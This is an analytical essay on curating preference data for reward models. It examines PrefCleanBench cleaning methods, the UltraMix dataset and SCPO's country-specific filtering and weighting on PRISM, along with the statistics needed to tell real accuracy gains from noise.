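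The conditions favoured selection, though, because labelling each pair on a single aspect guarantees some conflicts, and the rule uses the other aspects' labels to find them. Without such information, Qi and colleagues' rule gained about a point over random selection. Deng and colleagues' BeeS also gained a lot by avoiding pairs whose labels its scorers contradicted. Across these studies, selection seems to help language models most when a fixed dataset has many unreliable labels and the curator has a good way to recognise them.

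### Thirteen cleaning methods and no random subset

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) present PrefCleanBench, the broadest comparison of ways to clean preference data, covering 13 methods and four datasets. For each method, they trained Llama3-8B to imitate the preferred responses in the cleaned data, then ran DPO on the cleaned pairs. They compared the result with a model trained in the same two stages on the original data. The benchmark has no random subset of the same size, so none of its results separates the effect of choosing which pairs to keep from the effect of training on fewer pairs.

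The most consistent method was majority voting. Six public reward models scored each pair, and the method removed the pair if more than half of them preferred the rejected response. A seventh reward model, which had no vote, then scored the trained models' responses. Majority voting gave the highest average score of the 13 methods on every dataset:

| Dataset | Original data | Majority voting | Gain |
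|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | +1.29 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | +0.14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | +2.16 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | +0.33 |

The two smaller gains could be noise. When Yeh and Li varied how much data another method removed from PKU-SafeRLHF, the score showed no sensible trend, at 7.11 with 10% removed, 6.32 with 20% and 6.93 with 30%. For the methods that needed a removal rate, they reported the best result from four rates, which further favours those methods.

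The larger gains are harder to dismiss, but reward models selected the data and a reward model graded the results, so shared biases could account for part of the gains. Yeh and Li acknowledge that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints. A majority vote among reward models with similar biases would be especially likely to do this.

Five of the methods had two versions, one that removed suspect pairs and one that flipped their labels. Removal gave the higher average score in 16 of 20 comparisons. Yeh and Li looked at 50 pairs that majority voting had rejected from HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings, which flipping a label can't fix. Flipping had helped Liu and colleagues, but their human-guided filtering probably identified wrong labels more reliably. Removal also leaves a smaller dataset than flipping does, so even these paired versions differ in the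 amount of training as well as in how they treat bad pairs.

### The methods that keep 6,000 prompts

Comparison with a random subset matters most for two PrefCleanBench methods that keep only 6,000 prompts from each dataset. One favours complex prompts and the other a diverse set. Both ignore the responses and the label, so they can't directly identify mislabelled pairs.

Each DPO run made one pass through its data in batches of 64. If each prompt comes with one pair, the 6,000 prompts allow about 94 updates, however large the original dataset was:

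| Dataset | Original pairs | Share kept | Updates on original data | Gain: complex prompts | Gain: diverse prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 160,800 | 4% | 2,513 | +0.72 | +0.77 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 72,996 | 8% | 1,141 | +0.72 | +0.86 |
| UltraFeedback | 54,825 | 11% | 857 | −0.11 | −0.20 |
| HelpSteer2 | 8,677 | 69% | 136 | +0.01 | +0.17 |

The gains are largest on the two datasets that lost the most pairs, which is consistent with a benefit from using fewer pairs. But UltraFeedback also lost almost nine-tenths of its pairs and its results got slightly worse, so the pattern doesn't prove this. Training on 6,000 random prompts from one dataset would take only 94 DPO updates, and several such runs on each dataset would show whether selecting for complexity or diversity contributed anything.

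### Why a win-or-tie rate above 50% can be misleading

PrefCleanBench also reports a win-or-tie rate, which is how often GPT-4o judged a cleaned-data model's response at least as good as the original-data model's, on 200 prompts per dataset. Because ties count in the cleaned model's favour, two equally good models that tie on 30% of prompts and split the rest evenly would each have a rate of 65%. In general, if equally good models tie on a share t of prompts, each has a rate of (1 + t)/2.

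After cleaning, the average reward rose in only 22 of the 52 results, although the win-or-tie rate was above 50% in 45. One method removed pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF only when all six reward models preferred the rejected response. Its win-or-tie rate was 52.5%, even though its average reward fell from 6.32 to 3.27. Because this rate counts ties as wins, it can exceed 50% even when cleaning doesn't help. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately would avoid this problem, as would counting each tie as half a win.

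### A smaller dataset that improved as it grew

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) also reports that a smaller dataset outperformed a larger one. The smaller dataset, UltraMix, combines selected pairs from five public datasets. It has 190,000 pairs and is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the five. After DPO, a Llama model averaged 56.0% across 14 benchmarks with UltraMix and 54.0% with TuluDPO.

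Most of that lead on this model came from adding pairs and changing the mix of tasks, and only a small part came from strict filtering. The first version of UltraMix had 170,000 pairs and averaged 54.2%. Under looser quality rules, Djuhera and colleagues then added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, which raised the average to 55.4%, and 3,000 pairs that tested reasoning or asked for information, which raised it to 56.0%. Comparing UltraMix with a random subset of the same size, sources and mix of tasks would show how much the quality and reward filters contributed.

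## How does SCPO pick out a country's distinctive preferences?

SCPO is meant to fit a reward model to one country, whereas the selection rules so far are meant to improve a model for people in general. Oh and colleagues presented SCPO in 2026 at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. They made a separate model for each of seven countries in PRISM: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They left out countries with too few participants, as well as the United States and the United Kingdom, whose participants they take to represent the majority.

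Each country's model starts as a copy of a general reward model, either a small one from the open-source project OpenAssistant or the eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3. The same general model scores the country's training pairs, and those scores determine which pairs are kept and how much weight each one gets. Fine-tuning then produces an ordinary reward model that developers can use in RLHF.

### The filter and the weight

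Let r₊ be the general model's score for the response that the participant preferred, and r₋ its score for the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the reward gap, r₊ − r₋, into p, the probability that the general model gives to the participant's label. The filter keeps a pair if

p < τ,

where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. With τ at 0.5, only pairs whose labels the general model contradicts remain. With τ at 0.7, pairs with gaps of up to 0.85 remain too, so the training data also include labels that the general model mildly agrees with. Oh and colleagues used 0.5 by default and 0.7 after tuning. Because p depends on the label, participants have to label every pair before the filter can run, so it saves training but no annotation.

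The second step multiplies each remaining pair's training loss by

W = min(exp((r₊ − r₋)/β), 1).

The weight is 1 if the general model agrees with the label, and shrinks exponentially as the disagreement grows. It shrinks more slowly when the constant β is larger. The South African pair about the death penalty has a gap of −1.08, so its weight is 0.01 when β is 0.25, 0.34 when β is 1, and 0.76 when β is 4. The weights come from the original general model, so they stay the same even after the country's model has learned to agree with a label.

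Four of the paper's example pairs show the two steps with τ at 0.7 and β at 1:

| Prompt | r₊, r₋ | p | Filter | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting to learn Japanese at an older age (Canada) | −1.5, 4.75 | 0.002 | Keeps | 0.002 |
| How many countries use the death penalty (South Africa) | −0.06, 1.02 | 0.25 | Keeps | 0.34 |
| Handling a confrontational coworker (Canada) | 3.18, 3.16 | 0.505 | Keeps | 1 |
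| Why it is important not to be negative (New Zealand) | −3.62, −4.71 | 0.75 | Drops | none |

The general model scores the rejected response in the Japanese pair far above the chosen one, so the pair easily passes the filter but then gets almost no weight. The coworker pair gets full weight, although the general model scores its two responses almost equally, with the participant's choice slightly higher.

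### Why the two steps pull against each other

SCPO's filter favours labels that disagree with the general model, but its weight suppresses the strongest disagreements. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) describes the same conflict between older methods for training classifiers. Methods for noisy labels favour examples with a low loss, which are more likely to have correct labels, while methods for rare classes favour examples with a high loss, which are more likely to belong to the rare class. If the data are both noisy and unbalanced, each approach rests on a wrong assumption. A label that the general model contradicts has a high loss under that model, so SCPO's filter follows the rare-class approach and its weight follows the noisy-label approach.

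The conflict is clearer in the first training update. Without weights, a pair moves the scores in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.75 for the death-penalty pair. The weight of 0.34 reduces that to 0.25. The pair about negativity has a gap of almost the same size in the other direction, and it would also have moved the scores by 0.25 if the filter had kept it. When β is 1, the size of any pair's first effect depends only on the gap between the general model's two scores, whichever response the participant chose. The weight therefore gives agreeing and disagreeing labels the same influence when the gaps are equal, but the filter then removes most or all of the agreeing ones.

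Lowering τ makes the conflict worse. At 0.1, the lowest threshold Oh and colleagues tried, the filter keeps about 11% of the pairs. These pairs all have gaps below −2.2, so when β is 1, none has a weight above 0.11.

The paper lists the share of pairs that survive at each threshold with the OpenAssistant model. This is enough to estimate how the total weight divides between labels that the general model contradicts and labels that it agrees with, if the pairs are spread evenly between neighbouring thresholds. For every 100 of the countries' training pairs, with β at 1:

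| Pairs kept | Weights | Total weight on contradicted labels | Total weight on agreeing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Equal | 41 | 59 |
| τ = 0.7 | Equal | 41 | 18 |
| τ = 0.5 | Equal | 41 | 0 |
| All | SCPO | 15 | 59 |
| τ = 0.7 | SCPO | 15 | 18 |
| τ = 0.5 | SCPO | 15 | 0 |

At the tuned threshold of 0.7, about 70% of the retained labels contradict the general model, but they carry slightly less than half of the total weight. Pairs with p below 0.1 make up 18% of the retained pairs and carry about 2% of the weight. SCPO therefore trains mostly on pairs that the general model scores almost equally, rather than on the country's preferences that contradict it most strongly. Participants may still have had clear preferences about those nearly equal pairs, as the Canadian did in rating the two coworker answers 86 and 66.

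### Why filtering without weights can fail

When τ is 0.5 and all weights are equal, every training label contradicts the starting model's ranking. The model could fit all of them by reversing that ranking, but it would learn nothing about the country and would get wrong every pair it used to get right. When τ is 0.7, a reversed model would fit 70% of the labels. In the unfiltered data, 59% of the labels match the starting model's ranking, so reversing it would fit fewer labels than leaving it unchanged.

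The Tülu 3 results look very much like a reversal of the general model's preferences. That model averaged 62.5% pair accuracy across the seven countries, so reversing its choices would give 37.5%. The models that Oh and colleagues trained on filtered pairs without weights averaged 39.1%, and each country's score was within about five points of what a reversal would give. The change was less complete with the OpenAssistant model, which scored 46.9%, while a full reversal would give 41.5%. Oh and colleagues suggest that keeping only the disagreeing pairs may destabilise training. Reversal is a more specific explanation, and they could test it by checking whether the fine-tuned scores fall where the original ones rise.

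Adding the weights kept average accuracy above 60% with both general models, even at a threshold of 0.5, where no agreeing labels remain to preserve the order. This is probably because most of the remaining weight is on pairs with small gaps. A small adjustment can correct a gap of −0.2 and leave confident rankings such as the lawn pair's intact, whereas a gap of −6 needs a much larger change. Without weights, pairs with such large gaps produce the largest updates.

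### The case for muting strong disagreement

Oh and colleagues give two reasons for the weight. First, when the general model scores two responses almost equally and a country's participants choose one, the researchers think the choice probably reflects a subtle but real cultural difference, whereas a choice that strongly disagrees with the model goes against a broad consensus. Second, some labels are mistakes, and the researchers argue that a label is more likely to be one the more strongly the general model contradicts it.

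The first reason is hard to reconcile with the Bradley-Terry model, on which the method relies. As the paper explains, labels are noisiest when two responses are about equally good. If the general model scores two responses about equally and a country's participants are also indifferent between them, their choice is close to random and reveals no cultural difference. The reason works only for pairs where the participants clearly prefer one response and the general model scores both about equally, and those scores can't identify such pairs.

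The second reason depends on how far real preferences can differ between countries. Suppose 80% of labels follow the country's typical preference and 20% are coin flips. Suppose also that the country's true reward gaps differ from the general model's by random amounts with a mean of zero, following a bell curve. The share of contradicting labels that are genuine is then:

| General model's gap | Standard deviation of the differences: 1 | Standard deviation of the differences: 3 |
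|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 77% | 79% |
| −3 | 1% | 56% |

If a country's preferences usually differ little from the general model's, almost every strong disagreement is a mistake and a low weight makes sense. But if the differences are often large, more than half of the disagreements at a gap of −3 are genuine, and the weight is still only 0.05. The low weight is therefore justified only if the differences are small, and part of the reason to build a country-specific model is to find out how large they are.

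An earlier anonymous draft, *Multi-Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, already has the same weight (with β fixed at 1) and most of the same results. It briefly gives the cultural reason but not the argument about errors, so that argument may have been added later to explain a formula that already worked.

The published version also defines strong disagreement, or "divergence", backwards. It calls a pair divergent when the general model gives a high probability to the label of the country's participant. By that definition, the lawn pair, with a probability of 0.9996, would be one of the most divergent in the dataset, but the formula and the paper's examples treat it as full agreement. The draft used the word "extremeness" and doesn't contain this definition, so the error was probably introduced in revision and doesn't reflect a different method.

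### The risk to strongly held views

The main objection to the weight is that it reduces the influence of strongly held minority views as well as mistakes. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that annotators can disagree because they make errors, because a question is ambiguous, or because they hold different values.

SCPO's weight doesn't use PRISM's ratings, which give some evidence of how strongly people felt. Kirk and colleagues chose a slider over a simple choice between two responses partly to record the intensity of a preference. A Canadian participant rated two answers about whether Nietzsche was wrong 92 and 52, and that pair gets a weight of 0.25. The Chilean pair about cheating in exams, rated 94 and 93, gets 0.5. The Chilean pair counts twice as much, despite the much weaker preference, because the general model disagreed less with its label.

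A weight could include the difference between the two ratings, so that a strong disagreement counts for more when the participant also felt strongly. Kirk and colleagues warn that ratings are hard to compare between people, since one person's 20-point difference may mean as much as another's 50. Dividing each difference by the participant's usual spread would partly fix this.

The muting also compounds when people differ from the majority in several ways. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a user with minority tastes in formality, level of detail and communication style, none of which an averaged model satisfies. If each of these tastes lowers the general model's gap by 1, a pair that involves one of them has a weight of 0.37, while a pair that involves all three has a weight of 0.05. The people whom the general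 model serves worst would then have the least influence on the model meant to correct it.

Oh and colleagues regard the muting as a safeguard against training biased or harmful views into a country's model. Their examples of the most extreme pairs include a response with stray computer code, a rambling story about family Christmases, and a remark that the National party is for white middle-aged people. Few people would want a reward model to learn from the stray code, but some voters may well hold that opinion of the party, and the weight mutes both in the same way.

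### Is the general model a good reference?

SCPO treats the general model as a stand-in for mainstream preferences. Oh and colleagues don't assume that the general model is correct, but a disagreement with it is evidence of a country's distinctiveness only if it predicts other people's preferences well. The OpenAssistant model does this poorly. Its developers trained it on three English datasets: comparisons of answers to questions, comparisons of summaries, and synthetic pairs. According to its model card, *Reward model trained from human feedback*, its accuracy on held-out pairs was 59.1% for the answers, 66.8% for the summaries and 99.9% for the synthetic pairs. The developers suspect that some surface pattern in the synthetic data gives away the better response.

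The model therefore contradicts 41% of held-out labels from one of its own training sources, the same share as for the seven countries' training labels. The two datasets may not be equally difficult, but the match shows that a model this weak can produce that many disagreements without any cultural difference.

The Japanese pair looks like one of the general model's mistakes. The Canadian participant preferred a response that said Japanese is easier for many people to learn than some other languages. The rejected response began as a first-person account by someone aged 58 who had always wanted to learn a language, and the general model scored it more than six points higher. Preferring the first response doesn't seem especially Canadian. The label is probably right and would have helped correct the general model, but the pair's weight of 0.002 is too small for that.

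Researchers could check how often the general model contradicts PRISM labels from American and British participants. If it contradicts them as often as it contradicts labels from Chile or Israel, most of the disagreements probably reflect the model's errors or noisy labels. Researchers could also keep only the pairs where several independently trained general models contradict the label. This would filter out some disagreements caused by one model's quirks, but not those caused by biases the models share.

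Ren and colleagues use a small set of examples with trustworthy labels to weight the training data, instead of using a reference model to assess each label. For each training batch, their algorithm calculates whether giving an example slightly more weight would lower the loss on the trusted set. Examples that would lower it get a weight in proportion to the reduction, and the rest get zero. The method roughly triples training time. It improved image classifiers when some classes were rare and when many labels were wrong.

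For a country's reward model, the trusted set could consist of pairs that several people from that country labelled the same way. A label that strongly contradicts the general model could then keep a high weight if training on it helped the country's model predict the labels those people agreed on. Researchers would have to collect these repeated labels and test the finished model on different pairs.

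## How small a gain can a group's test set detect?

Researchers have to test a country's reward model on pairs from that country, and PRISM has few from each. Oh et al. set aside about 15% of each country's participants for testing. They don't report how many pairs this left, but the numbers can be inferred from their accuracies. For example, every single-run accuracy for Mexico matches a whole number of correct answers out of 122 (64.75% is 79 out of 122). By the same reasoning, Chile has 462 test pairs, and the seven countries have 2,265 in total.

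With so few pairs, luck in which ones end up in the test can move the measured accuracy by several points. If the true accuracy is p and the test has n independent pairs, the typical size of this error is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

True accuracy here means accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar pairs. About 95% of tests give a result within 1.96 standard errors of it. For a model with a true accuracy of 62%:

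| Test set | Pairs | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 122 | 4.4 points | ±8.6 |
| Chile | 462 | 2.3 points | ±4.4 |
| All seven countries | 2,265 | 1.0 points | ±2.0 |

A Mexican score of 62% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 53% to 71%.

Raj's seven-billion-parameter model was 64.0% accurate on 5,402 PRISM pairs from 278 participants. A half-billion-parameter version scored about three points lower. If choosing better data raised accuracy by three points, it would help about as much as making the smaller model 14 times larger.

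### Pairs needed to detect a three-point gain

The power of a test is the probability that it finds a statistically significant difference when there is a real one of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of test questions this takes, which for reward models becomes

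n = 7.85 × V / gain².

The constant comes from the two percentages, and V is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on one pair. If the models were tested on separate sets of pairs, V would be 2p(1 − p), or 0.47 at 62% accuracy. Detecting a gain of 0.03 would then take about 4,100 pairs per model.

Two models tested on the same pairs tend to get the same ones right. Pairs that both models get right or both get wrong don't help show which model is better. V is roughly the share of pairs that only one model gets right. If that share is 20%, V is 0.2 and about 1,750 pairs are enough.

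The 20% is realistic. Oh and colleagues' scores imply that the general model and a model fine-tuned on all of a country's pairs disagree on 19% of test pairs overall, and on 14% to 24% by country. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that V is often close to p(1 − p). At 62% accuracy, V would then be 24%, which raises the requirement to about 2,050 pairs. Two models fine-tuned from the same starting point on overlapping data may disagree less. If they disagreed on 10% of test pairs, about 870 pairs would be enough.

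Turning the formula around gives the smallest gain that a test can detect with 80% power:

| Pairs | Models treated as independent | Compared pair by pair, 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 122 | 17.4 points | 11.3 points |
| 462 | 8.9 points | 5.8 points |
| 2,265 | 4.0 points | 2.6 points |
| 5,402 | 2.6 points | 1.7 points |

None of the seven countries alone has enough pairs to detect a three-point gain reliably, but all seven combined do. Miller calculates a lower requirement of 969 questions for the same gain, but his example uses scores that can take any value between 0 and 1, which vary less than right-or-wrong results.

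Low power also makes significant results misleading. With 122 pairs and 20% disagreement, a measured gain has to reach about eight points to be significant. If the true gain is three points, every significant gain will be at least 2.6 times the true one.

### McNemar's test

The standard way to compare two models pair by pair is McNemar's test, which ignores pairs that both models get right or both get wrong. Let b be the number of pairs that only the new model gets right, and c the number that only the old one gets right. If the models are equally accurate, each of these pairs is equally likely to favour either model, like the toss of a fair coin. The test calculates the probability that b + c tosses would split at least as unevenly as b and c.

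Suppose two models disagree on 92 of Chile's 462 pairs, and the new one is right on 53 of them and the old one on 39. The new model's gain is 14 pairs, or three percentage points. But 92 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least this uneven about 18% of the time, so the result isn't significant. To be significant, the split would have to be at least 56 to 36, a gain of 4.3 percentage points.

For large samples, (b − c)² / (b + c) gives nearly the same answer. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, and here the value is 196 / 92, or 2.1. Readers can't work out b and c from two published accuracies, so to run either version they would need researchers to publish the two counts or the result for each pair.

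### Pairs from the same person

All these calculations assume independent pairs, but a model that misjudges one person's taste may get many of that person's pairs wrong together. The usual correction is the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of pairs per person and ρ is the correlation between results on two pairs from the same person. Dividing the number of pairs by the design effect gives the number of independent pairs that would be equally informative. PRISM has 67 residents of Mexico, so the Mexican test set probably comes from about ten people with 12 pairs each. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 2.1, the 122 pairs are worth about 58, and the standard error rises from 4.4 points to 6.4.

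Miller calculated standard errors with and without this kind of clustering on three language-model tests. Squaring the ratio of the two gives the design effect, and the formula then gives a rough ρ. Raj's confidence interval allows the same calculation for PRISM:

| Test | What links the items | Items per group | Design effect | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Same passage of text | 16 | 9.3 | 0.54 |
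| MGSM | Same question in ten languages | 10 | 3.5 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | Same passage of text | 3 | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| PRISM (Raj) | Same participant | 19 | 1.0 | About 0 |

Raj says he computed his PRISM intervals by resampling whole participants, yet the one for accuracy, 62.7% to 65.3%, is as wide as it would be if all 5,402 pairs were independent. His model apparently doesn't make errors much more often for some participants than for others. The difference between two models may still vary across participants, because a model that learns a preference only some of them share will gain mostly on their pairs.

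Resampling by person doesn't require a value for ρ. The researcher repeatedly draws as many participants as the test set has, with replacement, includes all the pairs from each one drawn, and recalculates the difference in accuracy. The middle 95% of these differences is the 95% confidence interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to paraphrased questions, resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. It also cites an estimate that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) can make these comparisons for both paired and clustered results.

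With only about ten people, even this interval is unreliable and tends to be too narrow. A cruder alternative is to count the people for whom the new model does better. With ten people, it would have to do better for at least nine for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, since a split of eight to two or wider, in either direction, happens by chance 11% of the time.

Splitting the training and test sets by person also matters. Raj's model scored 64.0% on people who had contributed nothing to its training data, but 68.3% on another set of PRISM pairs, from a cohort in which most participants had contributed. The 4.3-point difference may come partly from training on data from those people, though the two sets could differ in other ways.

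### Test pairs, training seeds and random subsets

The measured effect of curation depends on the choice of test pairs, the random subset drawn, and the training seed, which sets the order of the data.

Papers often report only the variation between training runs. For the model fine-tuned on all the Chilean pairs, Oh and colleagues give ±0.14 points over three seeds, while the standard error from the test pairs is 2.3 points. The ±0.14 measures how much the three runs differed on these 462 pairs, not how much their scores would change on another 462. Wang makes the same criticism of language-model evaluations that measure noise only by repeating runs on a fixed set of questions.

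If the sources of error are independent, their squared standard errors add. Suppose the comparison between a curated and a random subset in Chile has a standard error of 2.1 points from the test pairs, 0.6 from the random draws and 0.6 from the seeds. The total is √(2.1² + 0.6² + 0.6²), or about 2.3 points. Even averaging away all the error from draws and seeds would only reduce the total to 2.1 points. With a large test set, extra draws may help more than extra test pairs.

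Averaging each pair's results over repeated runs before comparing models can still help a small test set detect smaller differences. It removes disagreements between two models that another training seed would reverse. In Wang's example of a coding test with 164 problems, averaging over repeated answers lowers the smallest significant difference from 8 points to between 2 and 4. That example relies on language models varying their answers between attempts. A trained reward model always gives the same response the same score, so the benefit for reward models depends on how much their scores vary between training seeds.

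A curator can also use random subsets to check the test procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument* tests its method on two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. A curator with three random subsets can likewise compare each pair. If the test often finds a significant difference between them, its error bars are too small.

### Averaging over countries or over pairs

Oh and colleagues average the seven countries' accuracies, so each country counts for 14% of the result, although Mexico supplies only 5% of the pairs. A seven-point change in Mexico's accuracy moves this average by one point, but it would move the accuracy over all 2,265 pairs by 0.4 points.

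Equal weighting better shows how a typical country fares, because the countries with the most pairs can't dominate the average. But it is slightly noisier, with a standard error of 1.1 points compared with 1.0 for the pooled pairs, and Mexico alone accounts for about a third of the variance. Pooling reflects who happened to take part in PRISM and how much they wrote. If one average shows a gain and the other a loss, the gain probably depends on one or two countries.

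Testing each country separately also makes a false alarm more likely. If a method makes no difference in any country, and each of seven independent tests has a 5% risk of a false alarm, there is a 30% chance that at least one country will show a significant difference. Singling out the country with the largest gain is risky for the same reason, particularly if that country has the fewest pairs.

### Circular test sets

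To see whether a model has learned a country's distinctive preferences, a researcher may test it only on the disagreement subset, the test pairs where the general reward model contradicts the country's label. Oh and colleagues run this test alongside their main one, and they use the same general model to filter the training data.

The general model scores 0% on this subset by construction, and a model that reverses the general model's rankings scores 100%. A good model can therefore score lower on the subset than a useless one, which is why Oh and colleagues warn that a higher score isn't necessarily better.

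On the disagreement subset, even random changes to the general model's rankings look like progress. If noise reversed a random fifth of them, the model's accuracy on that subset would rise from 0% to 20%, while its accuracy on all the Chilean test pairs would fall from 54.5% to 52.7%.

To tell learning from noise, a researcher has to count the new errors as well as the corrections. The model fine-tuned on all the Chilean pairs corrected about 54 of the general model's 210 errors and introduced about 28 new ones among the 252 pairs that the general model had right. McNemar's test compares these two counts. If the models were equally accurate and the pairs independent, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. So the fine-tuned model learned something about Chilean preferences, even though it got only 26% of the disagreement subset right.

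Comparing two fine-tuned models on the subset is also unfair when one of them was trained on pairs filtered by the same general model. The filter favours training pairs that contradict the general model, so the new model moves away from it, and any such movement raises its score on the subset. A different general model could define the subset instead, but repeated labels from people inside and outside the country would be better.

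Circularity can affect the labels too. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on long research reports, using labels that come from language models' scores. It acknowledges that testing other language models against these labels could be self-fulfilling, but notes that only one of the 19 models tested helped produce them. This rules out most direct overlap, but the models could still share biases with those that produced the labels.

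### Annotators who contradict themselves

No model can predict labels perfectly if people would choose differently on another day. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for PRISM participants who had rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 comparisons, or 20%, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100.

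Ratings can shift without changing which response is rated higher, so these figures don't directly measure how many labels are wrong. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often people repeat their choices. Ten people compared the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had originally called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

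These repeats suggest a rough limit on accuracy. Suppose each person has a stable preference on each pair, and every choice matches it with probability q. Two choices by the same person on the same pair then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If q is 0.8, they agree 68% of the time, and a model that always predicted the stable preference would get 80% of the labels right. The limit is lower if people are more consistent on some pairs than on others. For example, if they always repeat their choice on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, they also agree with themselves 68% of the time, but even the best model would get only 68% of the labels right.

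Seventy-five comparisons by ten people are too few to estimate the limit precisely. They also involved replies with and without personal information about the user, so PRISM's limit may be different. A reward model for a country has to predict the choices of people who aren't in its training data, which lowers the limit further. Still, Raj's 64% may be closer to the best possible result than it looks.

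Inconsistent labels also make real improvements look smaller. If 80% of test labels match people's stable preferences and the errors are random, then

measured accuracy = 0.2 + 0.6 × accuracy on stable preferences.

A five-point improvement in accuracy on stable preferences would appear as a three-point gain, and a measured accuracy of 64% would correspond to 73% on stable preferences. Detecting a given improvement would take almost three times as many pairs as with perfect labels.

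Researchers can restrict the test to clear preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests only on pairs where people called one response much better, and in PRISM, researchers could use pairs with ratings far apart. This leaves fewer pairs and may remove subtle differences between countries, so they should also report results on the full test. Removing inconsistent annotators is riskier. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful on average, so excluding them reduces noise but also shifts the group's apparent views. With repeated labels from the same people, researchers could instead keep everyone and estimate how much of the remaining error a model could possibly remove.

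## Did selection or the smaller dataset raise accuracy for the seven countries?

In SCPO's random-subset test, selection raised average accuracy, while having fewer pairs lowered it slightly. For each country, Oh and colleagues fine-tuned the OpenAssistant model on three sets of pairs: all of them, the 58.45% that passed the filter at its tuned threshold of 0.7, and a random subset the same size as the filtered one. With all three sets, they used SCPO's weights, which greatly reduce the influence of labels that the general model strongly contradicts.

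| Country | Test pairs | All pairs | Random 58.45% | Selected 58.45% | Reduction effect | Selection effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 462 | 58.94 | 54.55 | 60.61 | −4.4 | +6.1 |
| South Africa | 281 | 64.77 | 65.84 | 64.41 | +1.1 | −1.4 |
| New Zealand | 359 | 58.96 | 60.17 | 61.56 | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| Australia | 411 | 60.18 | 58.64 | 60.58 | −1.5 | +1.9 |
| Mexico | 122 | 56.80 | 56.56 | 64.75 | −0.2 | +8.2 |
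| Israel | 284 | 65.61 | 63.38 | 68.31 | −2.2 | +4.9 |
| Canada | 346 | 62.62 | 62.72 | 65.90 | +0.1 | +3.2 |
| Average | | 61.13 | 60.26 | 63.73 | −0.87 | +3.47 |

Reward models trained on selected pairs were more accurate than those trained on random pairs in every country except South Africa. Mexico and Chile account for 59% of the average gain, and the other five countries gained an average of 2.0 points. The numbers of test pairs are inferred from the published percentages.

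Chile also accounts for most of the reduction effect. The model trained on random Chilean pairs got 252 of 462 test pairs right, as many as the general model did before fine-tuning. If that random sample was unlucky, the estimated reduction effect is too negative and the estimated selection effect is too large. If the random pairs had done as well as the full set in Chile, the average selection effect would be 2.8 points.

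### How much of the lead could be luck?

The percentages imply that the models trained on selected pairs got 1,432 of the 2,265 test pairs right, and those trained on random pairs got 1,360. The difference of 72 pairs is 3.2 percentage points, or about 2.2 standard errors if the two sets of results are independent. In a pair-by-pair comparison, it would be 3.4 standard errors if the two sets of results disagreed on 20% of the pairs.

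Many test pairs come from the same person, which weakens the evidence. PRISM includes 482 residents of these countries, so the test sets probably come from about 70 people, with about 32 pairs each. If the results on one person's pairs had a correlation of only 0.1, the lead would shrink to 1.7 standard errors.

Treating each country's selection effect as a single measurement avoids guessing that correlation. The seven effects have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 6.4 points for their average. That interval accounts for chance variation in the test participants, random draws and training runs, provided this variation is independent between countries. The same calculation for the reduction effect gives −2.7 to +1.0 points, so there is only weak evidence that removing pairs at random lowered accuracy.

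Oh and colleagues say they averaged three random draws per country, but they don't report how much the draws varied. The published scores for the random arm don't look like averages, because all 14 of them (seven on the full test sets and seven on the disagreement subsets) correspond to a whole number of correct answers. Each average of three runs would do that only about a third of the time. The scores probably come from a single draw per country, or perhaps from the median of three.

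### A threshold chosen on the test pairs

Oh and colleagues compared their nine thresholds on the test pairs, and the selected arm in the random-subset test is the best result from that search:

| Threshold | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs kept | 11% | 25% | 41% | 50% | 58% | 67% | 75% |
| Average accuracy | 45.55 | 54.72 | 60.98 | 62.47 | 63.73 | 61.93 | 61.27 |

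Choosing the 0.7 threshold probably exaggerates the advantage over the random subset. Accuracy at the thresholds on either side averages 62.2%, which is 1.9 points above the random subset, compared with 3.5 points at 0.7. However, the subsets at those thresholds have different sizes, and the true advantage at 0.7 could be between 1.9 and 3.5 points or outside that range.

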